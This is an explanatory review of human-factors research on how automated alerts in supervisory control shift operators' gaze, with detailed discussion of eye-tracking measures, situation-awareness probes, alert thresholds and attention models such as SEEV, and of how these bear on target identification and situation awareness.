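# How automated alerts change where supervising operators look: target identification and situation awareness

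## The operator's task, the alert, and how attention is measured

In supervisory control, a machine acts largely on its own while a person monitors it and steps in when needed. People who do this work include power station staff, operators of drones and ground robots, and, for much of a flight, airline pilots. Bao, Fang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Supervisors’ Visual Attention Allocation Modeling Using Hybrid Entropy* that as automation grows, more information reaches the operator's screens, while human attention stays as limited as before. Designers therefore add alerts, which are automatic signals, such as a coloured frame or a tone, that an event needs the operator's attention. An alert can help an operator find a target sooner and more often. Experiments have given mixed results on whether it also leaves the operator knowing less about everything else.

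An operator might sit at a desk with a map, two live video windows and a status panel. The map shows the positions of a drone and a ground robot. One window shows the drone's view from above and the other the robot's view from the street. The panel lists battery levels, speeds and faults. The operator has to find suspicious vehicles in the video and know where both machines are, which streets they have covered and where a vehicle was heading when it went out of view.

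In *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2013), 30 participants sat at a similar station, with a map, a robot's forward camera and two wide video views around the operator's own vehicle. They supervised a convoy of three vehicles, changed its route when a road was blocked or an intelligence report came in, and clicked on every armed person or vehicle they saw.

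The two jobs compete because the eye sees fine detail only in a small central region, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. An operator studying a vehicle in one window may notice a flash or a movement on the map but cannot make out what it is. Extra information can therefore slow a person down. In *Close Target Reconnaissance*, 22 men walked a two-kilometre patrol through a military training town with a handheld display. Those whose display included camera imagery from a robot 20 to 50 metres ahead were slower to respond to threats and to orient themselves than those without the imagery.

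Situation awareness is the operator's knowledge of the whole scene. It has three levels: perceiving what is in the environment, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. On the workstation above, an operator reaches the first level by seeing that the robot has stopped, the second by realising that rubble blocks its street, and the third by foreseeing that the drone's battery will run out before the robot catches up.

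An alert usually provides much less than that. In *Changes in operators' attention allocation patterns due to the presence of alerts* (2014), 40 infantry soldiers with combat experience watched aerial and ground video for suspicious vehicles entering and leaving a building. A yellow rectangle marked events that called for immediate attention, and the researchers varied how reliable it was. The rectangle showed that something had happened, but the soldiers had to work out what it was. Bao and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Christopher Wickens, add that bright or blinking features rarely influence a skilled operator's attention unless they have a meaning of their own. An alert is a bright feature that its designer has given a meaning, so it should draw the eyes even of people who have learned to ignore clutter.

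### Detection, identification and orientation

"Finding a target" can mean several things. Detection is noticing that something is there. Identification is establishing what it is, for instance a pickup truck with a weapon on it rather than a delivery van. Orientation is knowing where things are, such as which street the truck is in and how far it is from the robot. *Is more information better for dismounted soldiers?* similarly describes the challenge for soldiers who receive such video as understanding the global picture of the area and identifying potential threats in it.

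A display can help with target identification and do little for orientation. In *Is more information better?* (2013), 30 former infantry soldiers worked with either aerial video alone or both aerial and ground video. In one scenario, adding the ground view improved both identification and orientation. In the other, it improved identification and did not worsen orientation.

Drury, Richer and colleagues, in *Comparing Situation Awareness for Two Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Human Interface Approaches*, found that setting drone video inside a picture of the surrounding terrain helped people locate targets but barely changed how many they missed. Twelve people watched simulated video for lost hunters and marked each hunter on a paper map. They missed 3.1 hunters on average with the terrain picture and 3.3 with plain video, but their marks were closer to the true positions, 54 millimetres off instead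 of 66. The two scores partly overlap, because people often declined to mark a hunter they had seen but could not place, which counted as a miss, and the researchers assigned every unmarked hunter a location error of 125 millimetres.

Whether an experiment measures detection or identification depends on the task and what counts as a correct response, and the name researchers give the measure is a poor guide. Many experiments on "target identification" score only detection, because participants can press a key or click correctly without knowing what the object is. Wright and colleagues report "target detection", but their task required identification, because unarmed civilians and friendly soldiers walked the same simulated streets and participants had to tell armed from unarmed before clicking.

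### Recording where the operator looks

An eye tracker is a camera system that estimates where on the screen a person is looking, often 60 times a second. The raw record consists of fixations, in which the gaze stays nearly still, and saccades, the rapid jumps between them. Researchers divide the display into areas of interest, such as the map or one video window, and count the looks at each. Visual scanning is the sequence and distribution of the operator's looks across these areas.

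*Does effective gaze behavior lead to enhanced performance* (Brams, Hooge and colleagues, 2018) gives definitions that suit most of this research. A dwell is one visit to an area, from when the gaze enters until it leaves. A return to the same area, or revisit, counts as a new dwell. A transition is a shift of gaze from one area to another.

Dwell share is the percentage of viewing time spent on one area of interest. *How different augmented reality visualizations for drilling affect trajectory deviation* gives the usual calculation, which divides the total time on an area by the total time on the task. Suppose the operator with the two video windows works for 600 seconds, and the tracker records 210 seconds on the map, 180 on the drone video, 120 on the robot video, 30 on the status panel and 60 elsewhere. The map's dwell share is 210 ÷ 600, or 35%. The drone video has 30%, the robot video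 20% and the status panel 5%. If a researcher leaves out the 60 seconds spent elsewhere, the divisor is 540 and the map's share becomes 39%, so figures from two laboratories may differ only because they used different denominators.

Dwell shares add up to 100%, so if an alert raises the drone video's share from 30% to 45%, the other areas must lose 15 points between them. That loss alone is not evidence of harm. Dwell share also doesn't show how often the operator looks at an area or for how long each time. Those 180 seconds on the drone video could be ninety two-second glances or six thirty-second stares, and during each stare a fault on the status panel could go unread for half a minute. Counts of revisits and transitions distinguish these patterns.

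Researchers can also ask how orderly the scanning is. Scan entropy, which Brams and colleagues used, measures how hard it is to predict the next area from the present one:

H = −Σᵢ p(i) Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

Here p(i) is the proportion of dwells that fall on area i, and p(j|i) is the probability that the next dwell falls on area j after a dwell on area i. The entropy is zero for an operator who always looks from the map to the drone video, then the robot video, then the status panel, and back to the map. It is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, for an operator who always picks the next area at random from the other three. Brams and colleagues found that, with seven areas, the measure was stable only above 20 transitions, so it can't be used for the few seconds just after an alert.

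None of these measures has a fixed meaning. Brams and colleagues showed 24 pilots and 26 non-pilots half-minute cockpit videos in which one instrument might freeze. The pilots were more accurate than the non-pilots (64% against 48%), had shorter average dwells on an instrument (508 milliseconds against 682) and made more transitions. Among the pilots, though, the eight best performers made fewer dwells than the eight worst, so frequent shifts of gaze are not a reliable sign of skill.

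### Testing what the operator knows

Eye tracking records where a person looks, and many researchers take this as a fair sign of what the person is thinking about. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* calls this assumption the eye–mind hypothesis. How far it holds for awareness is disputed. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, places eye tracking at the first level of awareness, perception. To measure the other levels, understanding and anticipation, researchers mostly ask questions.

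A freeze probe stops the task and asks what the operator knows at that moment. The standard version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used it with six experienced drone pilots who supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones, in varying order. The researchers paused the simulation, hid the displays and asked one question for each level of situation awareness: which buildings have drones working on them now, how many buildings have finished surfaces, and which building will be finished next. Between 5 and 15 drones, the average score for perception rose from 0.65 to 0.80, while the score for comprehension fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The combined score fell only from 0.76 to 0.70, so it does not show either change. Six pilots are too few for firm numbers.

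The alternative is to ask questions one at a time while the task continues, and to record whether each answer is right and how long it takes. The best-known version is the Situation Present Assessment Method, or SPAM. The displays stay visible, so the operator can look up the answer or put off the question until a quiet moment. This suits a theory in which good awareness includes knowing where to look. However, workload also affects the score, since a busy operator answers late.

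*Measuring Situation Awareness* compares the two methods by how often each detected a difference in awareness that theory predicted. SAGAT did so in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended; the figure for SPAM was 64%. These percentages favour the freeze probe only if the predicted differences were real. When a study tests whether alerts lower awareness at all, a finding of no difference may be correct rather than a failure of the test. According to the review, freezes should also come at random times, but Wright and colleagues paused their task at three minutes and every four minutes after that, a pattern an attentive participant could learn.

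Questionnaires are easier to administer than probes. Operators rate their own awareness after the task, most often with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). But most studies that compared these ratings with probe scores found no significant correlation, and people who have done well tend to rate their awareness highly regardless of what they knew. Performance is not a reliable measure of awareness either. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between the two. An experiment showing that operators find more targets with an alert therefore does not show what they knew about the map.

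### Hits, misses, false alarms and the threshold

Alerts are sometimes wrong, and signal detection theory distinguishes four possible outcomes. A hit is an alert for a real event, a miss is a real event without an alert, a false alarm is an alert without a real event, and a correct rejection is the absence of both. The same terms apply to the operator, who may also miss a target or report one that is not there.

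Most alerts depend on a score. Software computes how closely a stretch of video resembles a target and triggers the alert if the score exceeds a threshold. A van in shadow can look like an armed truck, so the scores for targets and harmless objects overlap, and no threshold separates them completely. In a hypothetical example, a system checks 1,000 stretches of video, 20 of which contain a target. Its scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless scenes and on 2 for targets.

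| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 14 | 6 | 65 | 915 |
| 1.0 | 17 | 3 | 155 | 825 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 1 | 302 | 678 |

Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 0.5 catches five more targets and adds 237 false alarms. The software now accepts weaker evidence, which both trucks and vans produce, but it is no better at telling them apart. Because targets are rare, more than four alerts in five are false even at the strictest setting in the table. A designer who fears missed targets will choose a low threshold, so most of the alert's errors will be false alarms. Such an alert is called false-alarm-prone, while one with a high threshold is miss-prone because its errors are mostly missed events. Soldiers can expect to work with imperfect aids like these, and Chen and Terrence, at the US Army Research Laboratory, gave an imperfectly reliable target-recognition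 aid to people working as both gunner and robot operator.

Only better evidence reduces misses and false reports at once. In *Improving target detection in visual search through the augmenting multi sensory cues* (2013), 60 people searched several screens for targets, with and without touch and sound cues. With both cues together, they missed 86% fewer targets than with no cues and made 77% fewer false reports. A change in the participants' willingness to report targets could not have reduced both. The task tested detection, so the result does not show what the participants knew about the rest of the screens.

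### Three accounts of what an alert does

One account is that alerts pull attention away from the rest of the display. The operator looks at the marked spot and keeps looking, in the worst case for so long that they miss other important events, which is called attentional tunnelling. A second, opposing account is that alerts free attention, because an operator who trusts the yellow rectangle to appear can stop watching the video for it and study the map. The third is that how much alerts harm the operator's awareness depends on the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task a machine does, from gathering information to choosing and carrying out an action. A frame around a vehicle leaves the judgement to the operator, while software that also classifies the vehicle and sends the drone after it gives the operator far less reason to keep track of what is happening.

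The accounts disagree first about where operators direct the attention that the alert frees, whether to the map, to longer staring at the alerted window or to nothing useful. They also differ on which alert errors matter most. False alarms matter most if the harm comes from drawing operators to the marked spot, while misses matter most if the benefit depends on reliance (acting as if nothing is wrong while the alert is silent) rather than compliance (responding when the alert comes). The hardest disagreement is over whether operators who look at the map less also know less about it. Settling that requires experiments that record gaze and test knowledge in the same people, with and without the alert.

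## The view that alerts pull attention away from the rest of the display

On this view, an alert helps the operator notice the marked event and makes them miss things elsewhere for the same reason, which is that it draws their attention. When a yellow frame appears on the drone video, the operator looks at it and stops reading the map. Even a careful, well-trained operator who handles every alert correctly and doesn't trust alerts too much should therefore lose some information about the rest of the display.

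Suppose the frame appears around a vehicle. The frame is sudden, bright and meaningful, so the operator looks at it within a second. The operator might then spend another six seconds judging whether the vehicle is an armed pickup or a delivery van and reporting it. During that time the ground robot stops and its speed on the status panel drops to zero. Operators would often notice a change like that, but this one is studying fine detail in another window and misses it. When the operator resumes scanning, the panel shows a robot at rest. To realise that the robot has stopped, the operator has to look at the panel and remember that it was moving before.

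Attentional tunnelling is the extreme case, in which the operator attends to one thing for far too long. A one-second look at an alert is not tunnelling, even though the operator isn't reading the map during that second. Wickens (2005), in *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management*, treats tunnelling as one cause of breakdowns in managing several tasks. He reviews evidence that it occurs with head-up displays, with compelling three-dimensional displays, during fault handling, and when automation makes people complacent. Fault handling matters most here, since many alerts signal a fault. In 1972 the crew of an airliner became so absorbed in a landing gear problem that they stopped monitoring their altitude, and the aircraft crashed into the Florida Everglades.

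### How a cue shortens the search

An alert can also leave things unseen without any tunnelling, because it ends the search early. A standard model of visual search, which Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, uses to predict the benefit of cues, makes this easy to see:

T = a + tN/2

T is the search time, a is the time to confirm the target and respond, t is the time to inspect and reject one object, and N is the number of other objects in the scene. The searcher inspects objects one at a time and stops at the target, which on average is halfway through the objects. With a perfect cue, the searcher inspects only one object, and the search time falls to a + t.

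Suppose a scene holds 20 other objects, each inspection takes a quarter of a second, and confirming and responding takes one second. An unaided search then lasts 3.5 seconds on average and a cued search 1.25 seconds. The unaided searcher looks at about ten objects in that time, while the cued searcher looks at one. If one of the nine objects the cued searcher skipped was a second target, or a friendly soldier in the wrong place, the searcher missed it because of the cue, and the search time does not reflect that.

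In *Visual Search in Augmented Reality* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2022), participants looked for one of 32 toy-brick objects spread over the half-circle in front of them, wearing a headset that could overlay cues on the room. They took an average of 10.2 seconds without a cue, 9.2 seconds with a picture of the object in view, and 4.9 seconds with an arrow pointing to it. Showing people where to look therefore saved far more time than reminding them what to look for. Errors also fell, from 18.8% without a cue to 7.3% with the arrow. Each trial had only one target, so the experiment measured the benefit of cueing but could not detect whether cues made people miss other things.

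### Changes that an alert can hide

An alert can also hide a change elsewhere on the display the moment the alert appears, before it has held the operator's gaze. When an icon jumps to a new place on a map, the jump causes a brief flicker that draws the eye. If something else on the screen flashes at the same instant, the operator may look at the flash instead and then return to a map that seems normal. To notice the moved icon, the operator must then compare the map with a memory of it, which people do poorly. Psychologists call this failure to notice a change "change blindness."

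Durlach and Chen (2003), in *Visual Change Detection in Digital Military Displays*, point out that people often miss changes on a display that coincide with an eye blink, a screen flash or the relocation of a window. In a 2004 experiment by Paula Durlach using a military command map, detection of changes in icon position fell from 79% to 37% when a distracting event, such as a window closing, happened at the same time, according to Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*. Parasuraman and colleagues' own participants noticed 13.3% of icon moves while a robot's status bar was flashing and 35.2% at other times, although the flash was also a cue to switch to a different task.

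The drop in Durlach's experiment is large, and it affects what operators need to know to stay oriented, which is what unit has moved and where. But it probably overstates the effect of an ordinary alert, because a closing window changes much more of the screen at once than a coloured frame on one video image does. Masking also requires the alert and the map change to happen at nearly the same time, which would be rare if the two occurred independently.

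In practice, alerts and other changes on the display often occur together. Software that recognises a vehicle may draw a frame around it in the video and add an icon to the map at the same instant. A robot that hits an obstacle may trigger an alarm, stop, and change its symbol on the map at the same time. In such systems, each alert would tend to coincide with the changes that the operator needs to see.

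### Missed targets beside cued ones

Masking affects whether a person notices a change at the moment it happens, but a stationary target stays visible, so a person who misses one had the chance to see it. Researchers at the University of Illinois studied such misses in experiments on cues in helmet-mounted displays, which overlay symbols on the wearer's view of the world.

*Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) reports an early experiment in which eight military and eight civilian participants sat in a small room with hilly terrain projected on the walls. They wore glasses that simulated a helmet display and searched for camouflaged tanks, camouflaged soldiers and black land mines. On some trials an arrow pointed towards the target and turned into a lock-on symbol once the target was in view. The arrow cued every tank,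 half of the mines and none of the soldiers, and it was always accurate.

On one trial in ten, a nuclear device was also present. It was always within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier, and no arrow pointed to it. The researchers made the device stand out more from the terrain than the other targets did and told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else.

The arrow helped with the expected targets. Participants found nearly all of the mines with or without it, but they found the cued ones much faster. They found the nuclear device on 72% of trials when it lay near an uncued soldier but on only 53% when it lay near a cued tank, even though the arrow directed them almost straight to it and the device was more important and easier to see than the tank.

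That is strong support for the idea that a cue narrows attention, but it does not show how. A trial ended as soon as the participant reported one object, so when both a tank and a device were present, only the first one reported counted, and the arrow made that more likely to be the tank. Participants who missed the device may have found the tank, reported it and moved on, as the search model predicts, rather than stared at it. The outcome is equally bad for a person whose job includes looking for nuclear devices, but the remedy differs. Someone who stares too long needs help looking away from the marked spot, while someone who stops too early needs a reason to keep searching.

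Part of the 19-point gap could also be due to the targets' appearance rather than the cue, because tanks and soldiers look different even though the researchers matched their contrast with the terrain.

Warden and colleagues instead attribute the losses in this line of research to clutter, because symbols laid over a scene make small objects behind them harder to see. Clutter could explain why losses are larger with a helmet display than with a handheld one, which puts nothing in front of the scene. It is less convincing as an explanation for the gap between 72% and 53%, because the compass scale and other permanent symbols were on the display in both cases, and tank trials added only a small arrow or lock-on symbol. For operators at a desk, clutter on the video would not make a map in a separate window harder to read, but alerts that pull attention to the video would still draw it away from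 the map.

Yeh and colleagues also tested participants' memory of the scene. After each block of 20 trials, participants chose which of four pictures showed the targets in their correct places. They were right about half the time, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. Every block mixed cued and uncued targets, so these scores cannot show whether cueing harmed participants' knowledge of the terrain.

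### What happens when the cue is less reliable

People have little reason to look away from a cue that is always right. In a later experiment, reported in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, Yeh and Wickens (2000) asked 16 military personnel to find camouflaged targets in terrain, half of them while actively steering through it. The cues were either always right or right 75% of the time. As before, they helped with expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected ones, but both effects were smaller when the cues were less reliable. *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000), a dissertation that probably covers the same experiment, also reports that participants found more of the unexpected targets beside a cued object when the cues were only partly reliable.

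This result counts against the simplest version of the account, in which the cue does harm only because it is bright and sudden. A symbol is equally conspicuous whether or not people trust it, so reliability should have made no difference. The participants' beliefs about the cue must have played a part. People who had seen it fail presumably checked the surroundings before they relied on it, so it saved them less time but they also missed less. An alert's pull on attention is then partly a reflex and partly a decision about how much more looking is worthwhile. Training and instruction can change that decision in a way they can't change the reflex.

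The most direct follow-up to this work, Warden's 2024 dissertation, gives weaker support. It reports three experiments: one on a wide desktop display, one with an augmented-reality headset, and one with moving scenes in virtual reality. In all three, participants searched for a routine target, with or without a cue. Sometimes an uncued target that was less expected but higher in priority was also present. Some participants received a double cue, in which one symbol gave the general direction and another marked the exact object.

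Cues made the searches more efficient in every experiment. The double cue helped most with the headset. Its narrow field of view often left the target out of sight, so people needed to know which way to turn before a mark on the object could help them. Warden found only a trend toward participants missing the uncued high-priority target more often when the routine target had a cue, and the difference could have been due to chance.

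It was much clearer that participants followed cues marking the wrong object, and the double cue made this slightly worse. Trusting a wrong cue is a mistake about the marked spot and does not show that people had lost track of anything elsewhere, so researchers studying how alerts affect awareness of the whole scene should count the two errors separately. Together with the 1998 result, Warden's trend suggests that a cue can cause people to miss a neighbouring target, but that the size of the loss depends heavily on the task.

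### Highlighted icons in a drone monitoring task

The helmet experiments measured what people found but did not record their eye movements. Wu and Feit (2025), in *Understanding and Predicting Temporal Visual Attention Influenced by Dynamic Highlights*, recorded both gaze and awareness in a task much closer to supervisory control. They recruited 28 people aged 20 to 37 at Saarland University in Germany, only five of whom had more than basic experience of flying drones. The screen showed a map and a block of eight icons for each drone, 32 icons in all. In each block, four icons concerned safety (battery level, wind speed, rotor condition and a warning about no-fly zones). The other four showed speed, altitude, distance to the destination and the weather.

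Each participant monitored the drones for four five-minute sessions, which the researchers divided into 80 intervals of 15 seconds. In 64 of these intervals, a safety icon entered a critical range, for instance when a battery fell below 10%. The icon's background turned yellow in 33 of those cases, while only the value changed in the other 31. Participants pressed the space bar when they noticed a critical situation. They also had to keep track of every other icon, because the task stopped 20 times for a freeze probe with two questions about icon values.

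The highlight worked very well as an alert:

| Measure | With highlight | Without highlight |
|---|---|---|
| Critical situations detected | 96.2% | 74.8% |
| Time to respond | 1.33 s | 5.16 s |
| Looks at the icons in the probe questions | 1.27 | 2.62 |
| Shifts of gaze between areas, per second | 2.54 | 3.08 |
| Awareness score (share of the maximum) | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The response times did not overlap at all. Every participant's average with the highlight was shorter than any participant's average without it.

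To follow attention from moment to moment, Wu and Feit used a measure called normalised saliency. They pooled the fixations of all participants at each moment, smoothed them into a map of where the group was looking, and added up the values over the area of each icon. The normalised saliency of icon k at time t is that icon's share of the total:

NS(k, t) = S(k, t) ÷ Σⱼ S(j, t)

Here S(k, t) is how much people look at icon k at time t, and the sum is over all icons. If people looked at the 32 icons equally, each would score 1/32, or about 0.03. An icon scores 0.5 when people look at it as much as at the other 31 combined. Unlike dwell share, which describes one person over a whole task, normalised saliency describes a group at one moment. Wu and Feit calculated it every tenth of a second.

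Within a second of the yellow background appearing, the highlighted icon's score rose to about 0.5, roughly 16 times its even share. By the end of five seconds it had fallen close to the score of a critical icon without a highlight, which never rose much above 0.1. Meanwhile, the scores of the icons in the probe questions dipped and recovered. This sequence fits the account's prediction that an alert captures attention and operators neglect the rest of the display before their attention to it recovers. Wu and Feit describe the first moments as a clear tunnelling effect.

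By the stricter definition, this was hardly tunnelling. Participants looked away from the highlighted icon soon after they responded to it. Over the whole interval, they also looked at it less often than at a critical icon without a highlight (6.4 fixations against 8.7) and returned to it less often (2.2 times against 2.7). The highlight concentrated their attention in a short burst but reduced the total attention they gave the icon, which counts against the view that alerts keep people staring.

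The short recovery time also limits how much harm to expect. The 33 highlights appeared over 20 minutes of monitoring, about one every 36 seconds. If each disrupted scanning for five seconds, the total would be 165 of 1,200 seconds, or 14% of the time. For an operator who received one alert every ten minutes, it would be less than 1%. The disruption matters most when alerts come so close together that the operator never gets back to the map, as in an alarm flood.

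### Awareness scores that barely differed

The awareness scores do not show that the highlights left participants knowing less. Participants looked at the icons in the probe questions about half as often in the highlighted situations, but they scored 0.49 with the highlight and 0.51 without it, a difference well within chance. Wu and Feit had predicted that less exploration might reduce awareness, but they found no reliable drop in awareness even though exploration fell.

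The finding deserves as much weight as the gaze data, but it has limits. Participants scored close to one half, so they got many of the questions wrong in both conditions. Scores also varied widely between participants, with standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.22. If the two sets of scores are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for the true difference runs from 13 points worse with the highlight to 9 points better. A large loss of awareness is therefore unlikely, but a moderate loss is possible.

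The probes were also unevenly spread. Five of the 20 fell in highlighted situations, 13 in critical situations without a highlight, and two when nothing was critical. Each participant answered ten questions in highlighted situations and 26 in critical situations without a highlight. Every participant had the same schedule, so the questions in the two conditions concerned different icons at different moments, and one set may have been harder. This weakens the gaze comparison as well. Losing five seconds of a 15-second interval should reduce looks at the other icons by about a third, but they fell by about half. Either the highlight affected gaze for longer than the saliency curve suggests, or the icons in the two sets of questions attracted different amounts of attention to begin with.

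Averaging results across probe times could also hide a short-lived loss, because a question two seconds after the highlight appears comes in the middle of the burst, while one ten seconds later comes after people have recovered. Participants were asked only for the values of icons, which tests the first level of situation awareness but not whether they understood what the drones were doing or could say what would happen next.

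Defenders of the account can also argue that the task made recovery unusually easy. Participants watched icons, not live video. They could read a yellow battery icon showing 8% at a glance, and their only response was to press the space bar. An operator who sees a frame around a distant vehicle has to identify the vehicle, perhaps follow it down a street, and decide whether to send the robot after it. This keeps the operator's eyes on one window, so the burst could last far longer than five seconds. The participants were also mostly novices from a university, and experienced operators may have scanning habits that bring them back to the map sooner. Wu and Feit later trained a model to predict how attention to a highlighted icon rises and falls, but they used data from the same 28 people and the same display.

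The experiment also provides little evidence about how people would scan if they could count on a highlight every time. Highlighted and unhighlighted situations were randomly mixed within the same sessions, and the highlight failed to mark 31 of the 64 critical situations, so participants had to keep checking the safety icons themselves. The comparison isolates the effect of a highlight on attention in the seconds after it appears.

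## The view that alerts free attention for the rest of the display

When operators trust an alert, they can stop checking what it covers and look elsewhere. On this view, most of the benefit comes between alerts. Wu and Feit's participants had little chance to benefit this way because the highlight they were given was so unreliable.

The view assumes that people ordinarily look at each part of a display about as often as it needs checking. If they do, then when an alert makes one area less worth checking, they will shift some of their looks to other areas. If they scan out of habit or watch whatever moves, the looks they save may not help them.

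### How often a person needs to look

John Senders, who studied how people work with machines, gave this assumption a mathematical form in experiments he began in the 1950s. He seated people in front of four or six dials whose pointers moved unpredictably, asked them to press a button when any pointer crossed a limit, and filmed their eyes. Each pointer followed the sum of many sine waves, and its bandwidth was the highest frequency in that sum. A low-bandwidth pointer drifts slowly, but as bandwidth increases, the pointer can move fast enough to swing past its limit and back between two looks.

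Eisma, Hancock and de Winter (2020), in *On Senders’s Models of Visual Sampling Behavior*, explain that Senders took his prediction from communication engineering. To reconstruct a signal without losing information, an observer must sample it at least twice as often as its highest frequency. A dial with a bandwidth of 0.48 cycles per second (hertz) therefore needs a look about once a second. If W is the bandwidth and D is the length of a look in seconds, the dial demands this share of the observer's time:

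T = 2W × D

If each look lasts 0.3 seconds, an operator has to spend 2 × 0.48 × 0.3, or 29%, of the time looking at the 0.48-hertz dial and less than 2% looking at a 0.03-hertz dial. If the percentages for all the dials add up to more than 100%, nobody can keep up.

Five participants who watched four dials looked at each one at 2.44 times its bandwidth, a little more often than the theorem requires. With six dials, the frequency of looks still rose in a straight line with bandwidth, but only a quarter as steeply. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, repeated the six-dial task with a modern eye tracker and 86 participants and found almost the same line.

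Overload probably explains the shallower slope. Looks in the repeated experiment lasted from about 0.4 seconds on the slowest dial to 0.6 seconds on the fastest. At those durations, the six dials demand about 125% of an observer's time. The fastest dial accounts for 56 percentage points of that, so a reliable tone for it would leave only the other five dials' 69%, which one person can manage.

Senders knew that people vary the time between looks. He described a person reading beside a swimming pool while an infant crawls on the grass. The reader looks up sooner if the infant was near the edge at the last look, was heading for the water, or is an active child. Between looks, the reader grows less certain where the infant is, and looks again when the risk seems too high. With a trustworthy alarm at the edge of the pool, the reader could go much longer between looks.

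Learned expectations may explain less of this behaviour than Senders thought. In *Expectancy or Salience?*, Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023) had 33 students monitor six dials, sometimes with the whole screen visible and sometimes through a circular window that followed their gaze and hid the other dials. The slope relating looks to bandwidth averaged 0.47 with the full view but only 0.095 with the window, and the window reduced the share of crossings the students detected from 47% to 31%. Much of their apparently sensible sampling had come from seeing fast pointers move in their peripheral vision.

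Each trial lasted only a minute, and the dials changed places between trials, so the students had little chance to learn which ones to watch, whereas Senders had trained his participants for up to 30 hours. Experience does change scanning. In *Attention control in a demanding dynamic time-sharing environment*, the average length of people's visits to four subtasks depended on how often events occurred there and how much people had practised. Still, if movement guides much of scanning, the looks that an alert saves may tend to go to live video, which moves all the time, rather than to a map on which an icon shifts occasionally.

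### Salience, effort, expectancy and value

Christopher Wickens combined Senders's idea with three other influences in a model called SEEV, after its four terms. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, a paper that Wickens co-wrote, give this formula:

P(A) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

P(A) is the probability that the operator will attend to area A. The capital letters stand for properties of the display, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each property influences the operator.

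Salience, S, is how strongly an event catches the eye. In the NASA pilot-simulation software that Gore and colleagues were extending, it ranges from 1 for a change with no increase in brightness to 4 for repeated flashing. Salience is a property of the event, so a panel is salient only while it shows an alert. Effort, EF, is how much work it takes to move the gaze, and is the only term that makes a look less likely. The software calculates it as the angle from the current area to the next, divided by 90 degrees, with a maximum of 1.

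Expectancy (EX) is how often an area provides new information, which Senders called bandwidth. Value (V) is how much the information matters. To calculate an area's value, Gore and colleagues multiply the importance of each task by the area's relevance to that task, then add the products. In their example, a pilot rates the importance of avoiding a collision at 0.8 and of holding speed and heading at 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.50. The main flight display has a relevance of 0 to the first task and 0.4 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08.

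An alert affects two of the four terms. While active, it adds salience, which in the NASA software can outweigh everything else until the simulated pilot has looked at the alert and detected it. When the alert is silent, it should lower the expectancy of the area it covers, because a look there will seldom reveal anything the alert would not have signaled. The formula is therefore compatible with both the view that alerts pull attention away, which stresses the first effect, and the view that they free attention, which stresses the second.

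The model describes scanning well when the display stays the same. In 2003, Wickens, Goh and colleagues recorded the gaze of 12 pilots in a flight simulator. A version of the model from an earlier experiment accounted for 94% of the variance in their scanning. *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces* also reports good predictions for supervisory monitoring tasks. To study value, Bao and colleagues had 14 students watch the speeds of four subway ventilation fans and gave them more points for catching an overload on a more important fan. The students' attention agreed well with a model in which important areas receive more looks.

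These results show that where people look on a given display follows expectancy and value, but not how fully people redistribute their looks after an alert takes over monitoring one area. Measuring that requires comparing the same work with and without the alert.

### Reliance and compliance

The distinction between reliance and compliance comes from Meyer (2001). Suppose a tone sounds whenever a gauge leaves its safe range. A fully reliant operator never checks the gauges while the tone is silent, so all the attention that checking would take is free for other work. A fully compliant operator drops other work and looks at the gauges as soon as the tone sounds.

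Misses should reduce operators' reliance on an alert's silence, while false alarms should reduce their compliance when it sounds. After an alert has missed a few failures, operators can no longer assume that silence means all is well, so they go back to checking the gauges and have less time for the map. After false alarms, they can still trust silence but have less reason to believe the alert, so they are slower to look when it sounds.

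In these terms, an alert frees attention only through reliance, because compliance uses attention. An alert that gives many false alarms but rarely misses anything should therefore free almost as much attention as a perfect one, even if it is irritating. Reliance also carries a risk, since an operator who has stopped checking will not see a failure that the alert misses.

### An invented example

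To see how the two effects combine, suppose an operator divides looks among a video window, a map and a set of gauges. A simplified version of SEEV leaves out salience and effort and weights each area by its expectancy times its value. Multiplying makes sense because an area that never changes is not worth a look, however important it is.

The video changes often and matters a fair amount (3 × 2 = 6). The map changes slowly but matters most (1 × 4 = 4). The gauges change at a moderate rate and matter least (2 × 1 = 2). Each area's share of looks is its weight divided by the total, 12.

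| Area | Weight, no alert | Share | Weight, gauge alert | Share | Weight, video alert | Share between alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 6 | 50% | 6 | 57% | 3 | 33% |
| Map | 4 | 33% | 4 | 38% | 4 | 44% |
| Gauges | 2 | 17% | 0.5 | 5% | 2 | 22% |

A reliable alert on the gauges cuts their weight to 0.5. The operator then looks more at both the video and the map without having to decide to, and most of the saved time goes to the video because it had the larger weight to begin with.

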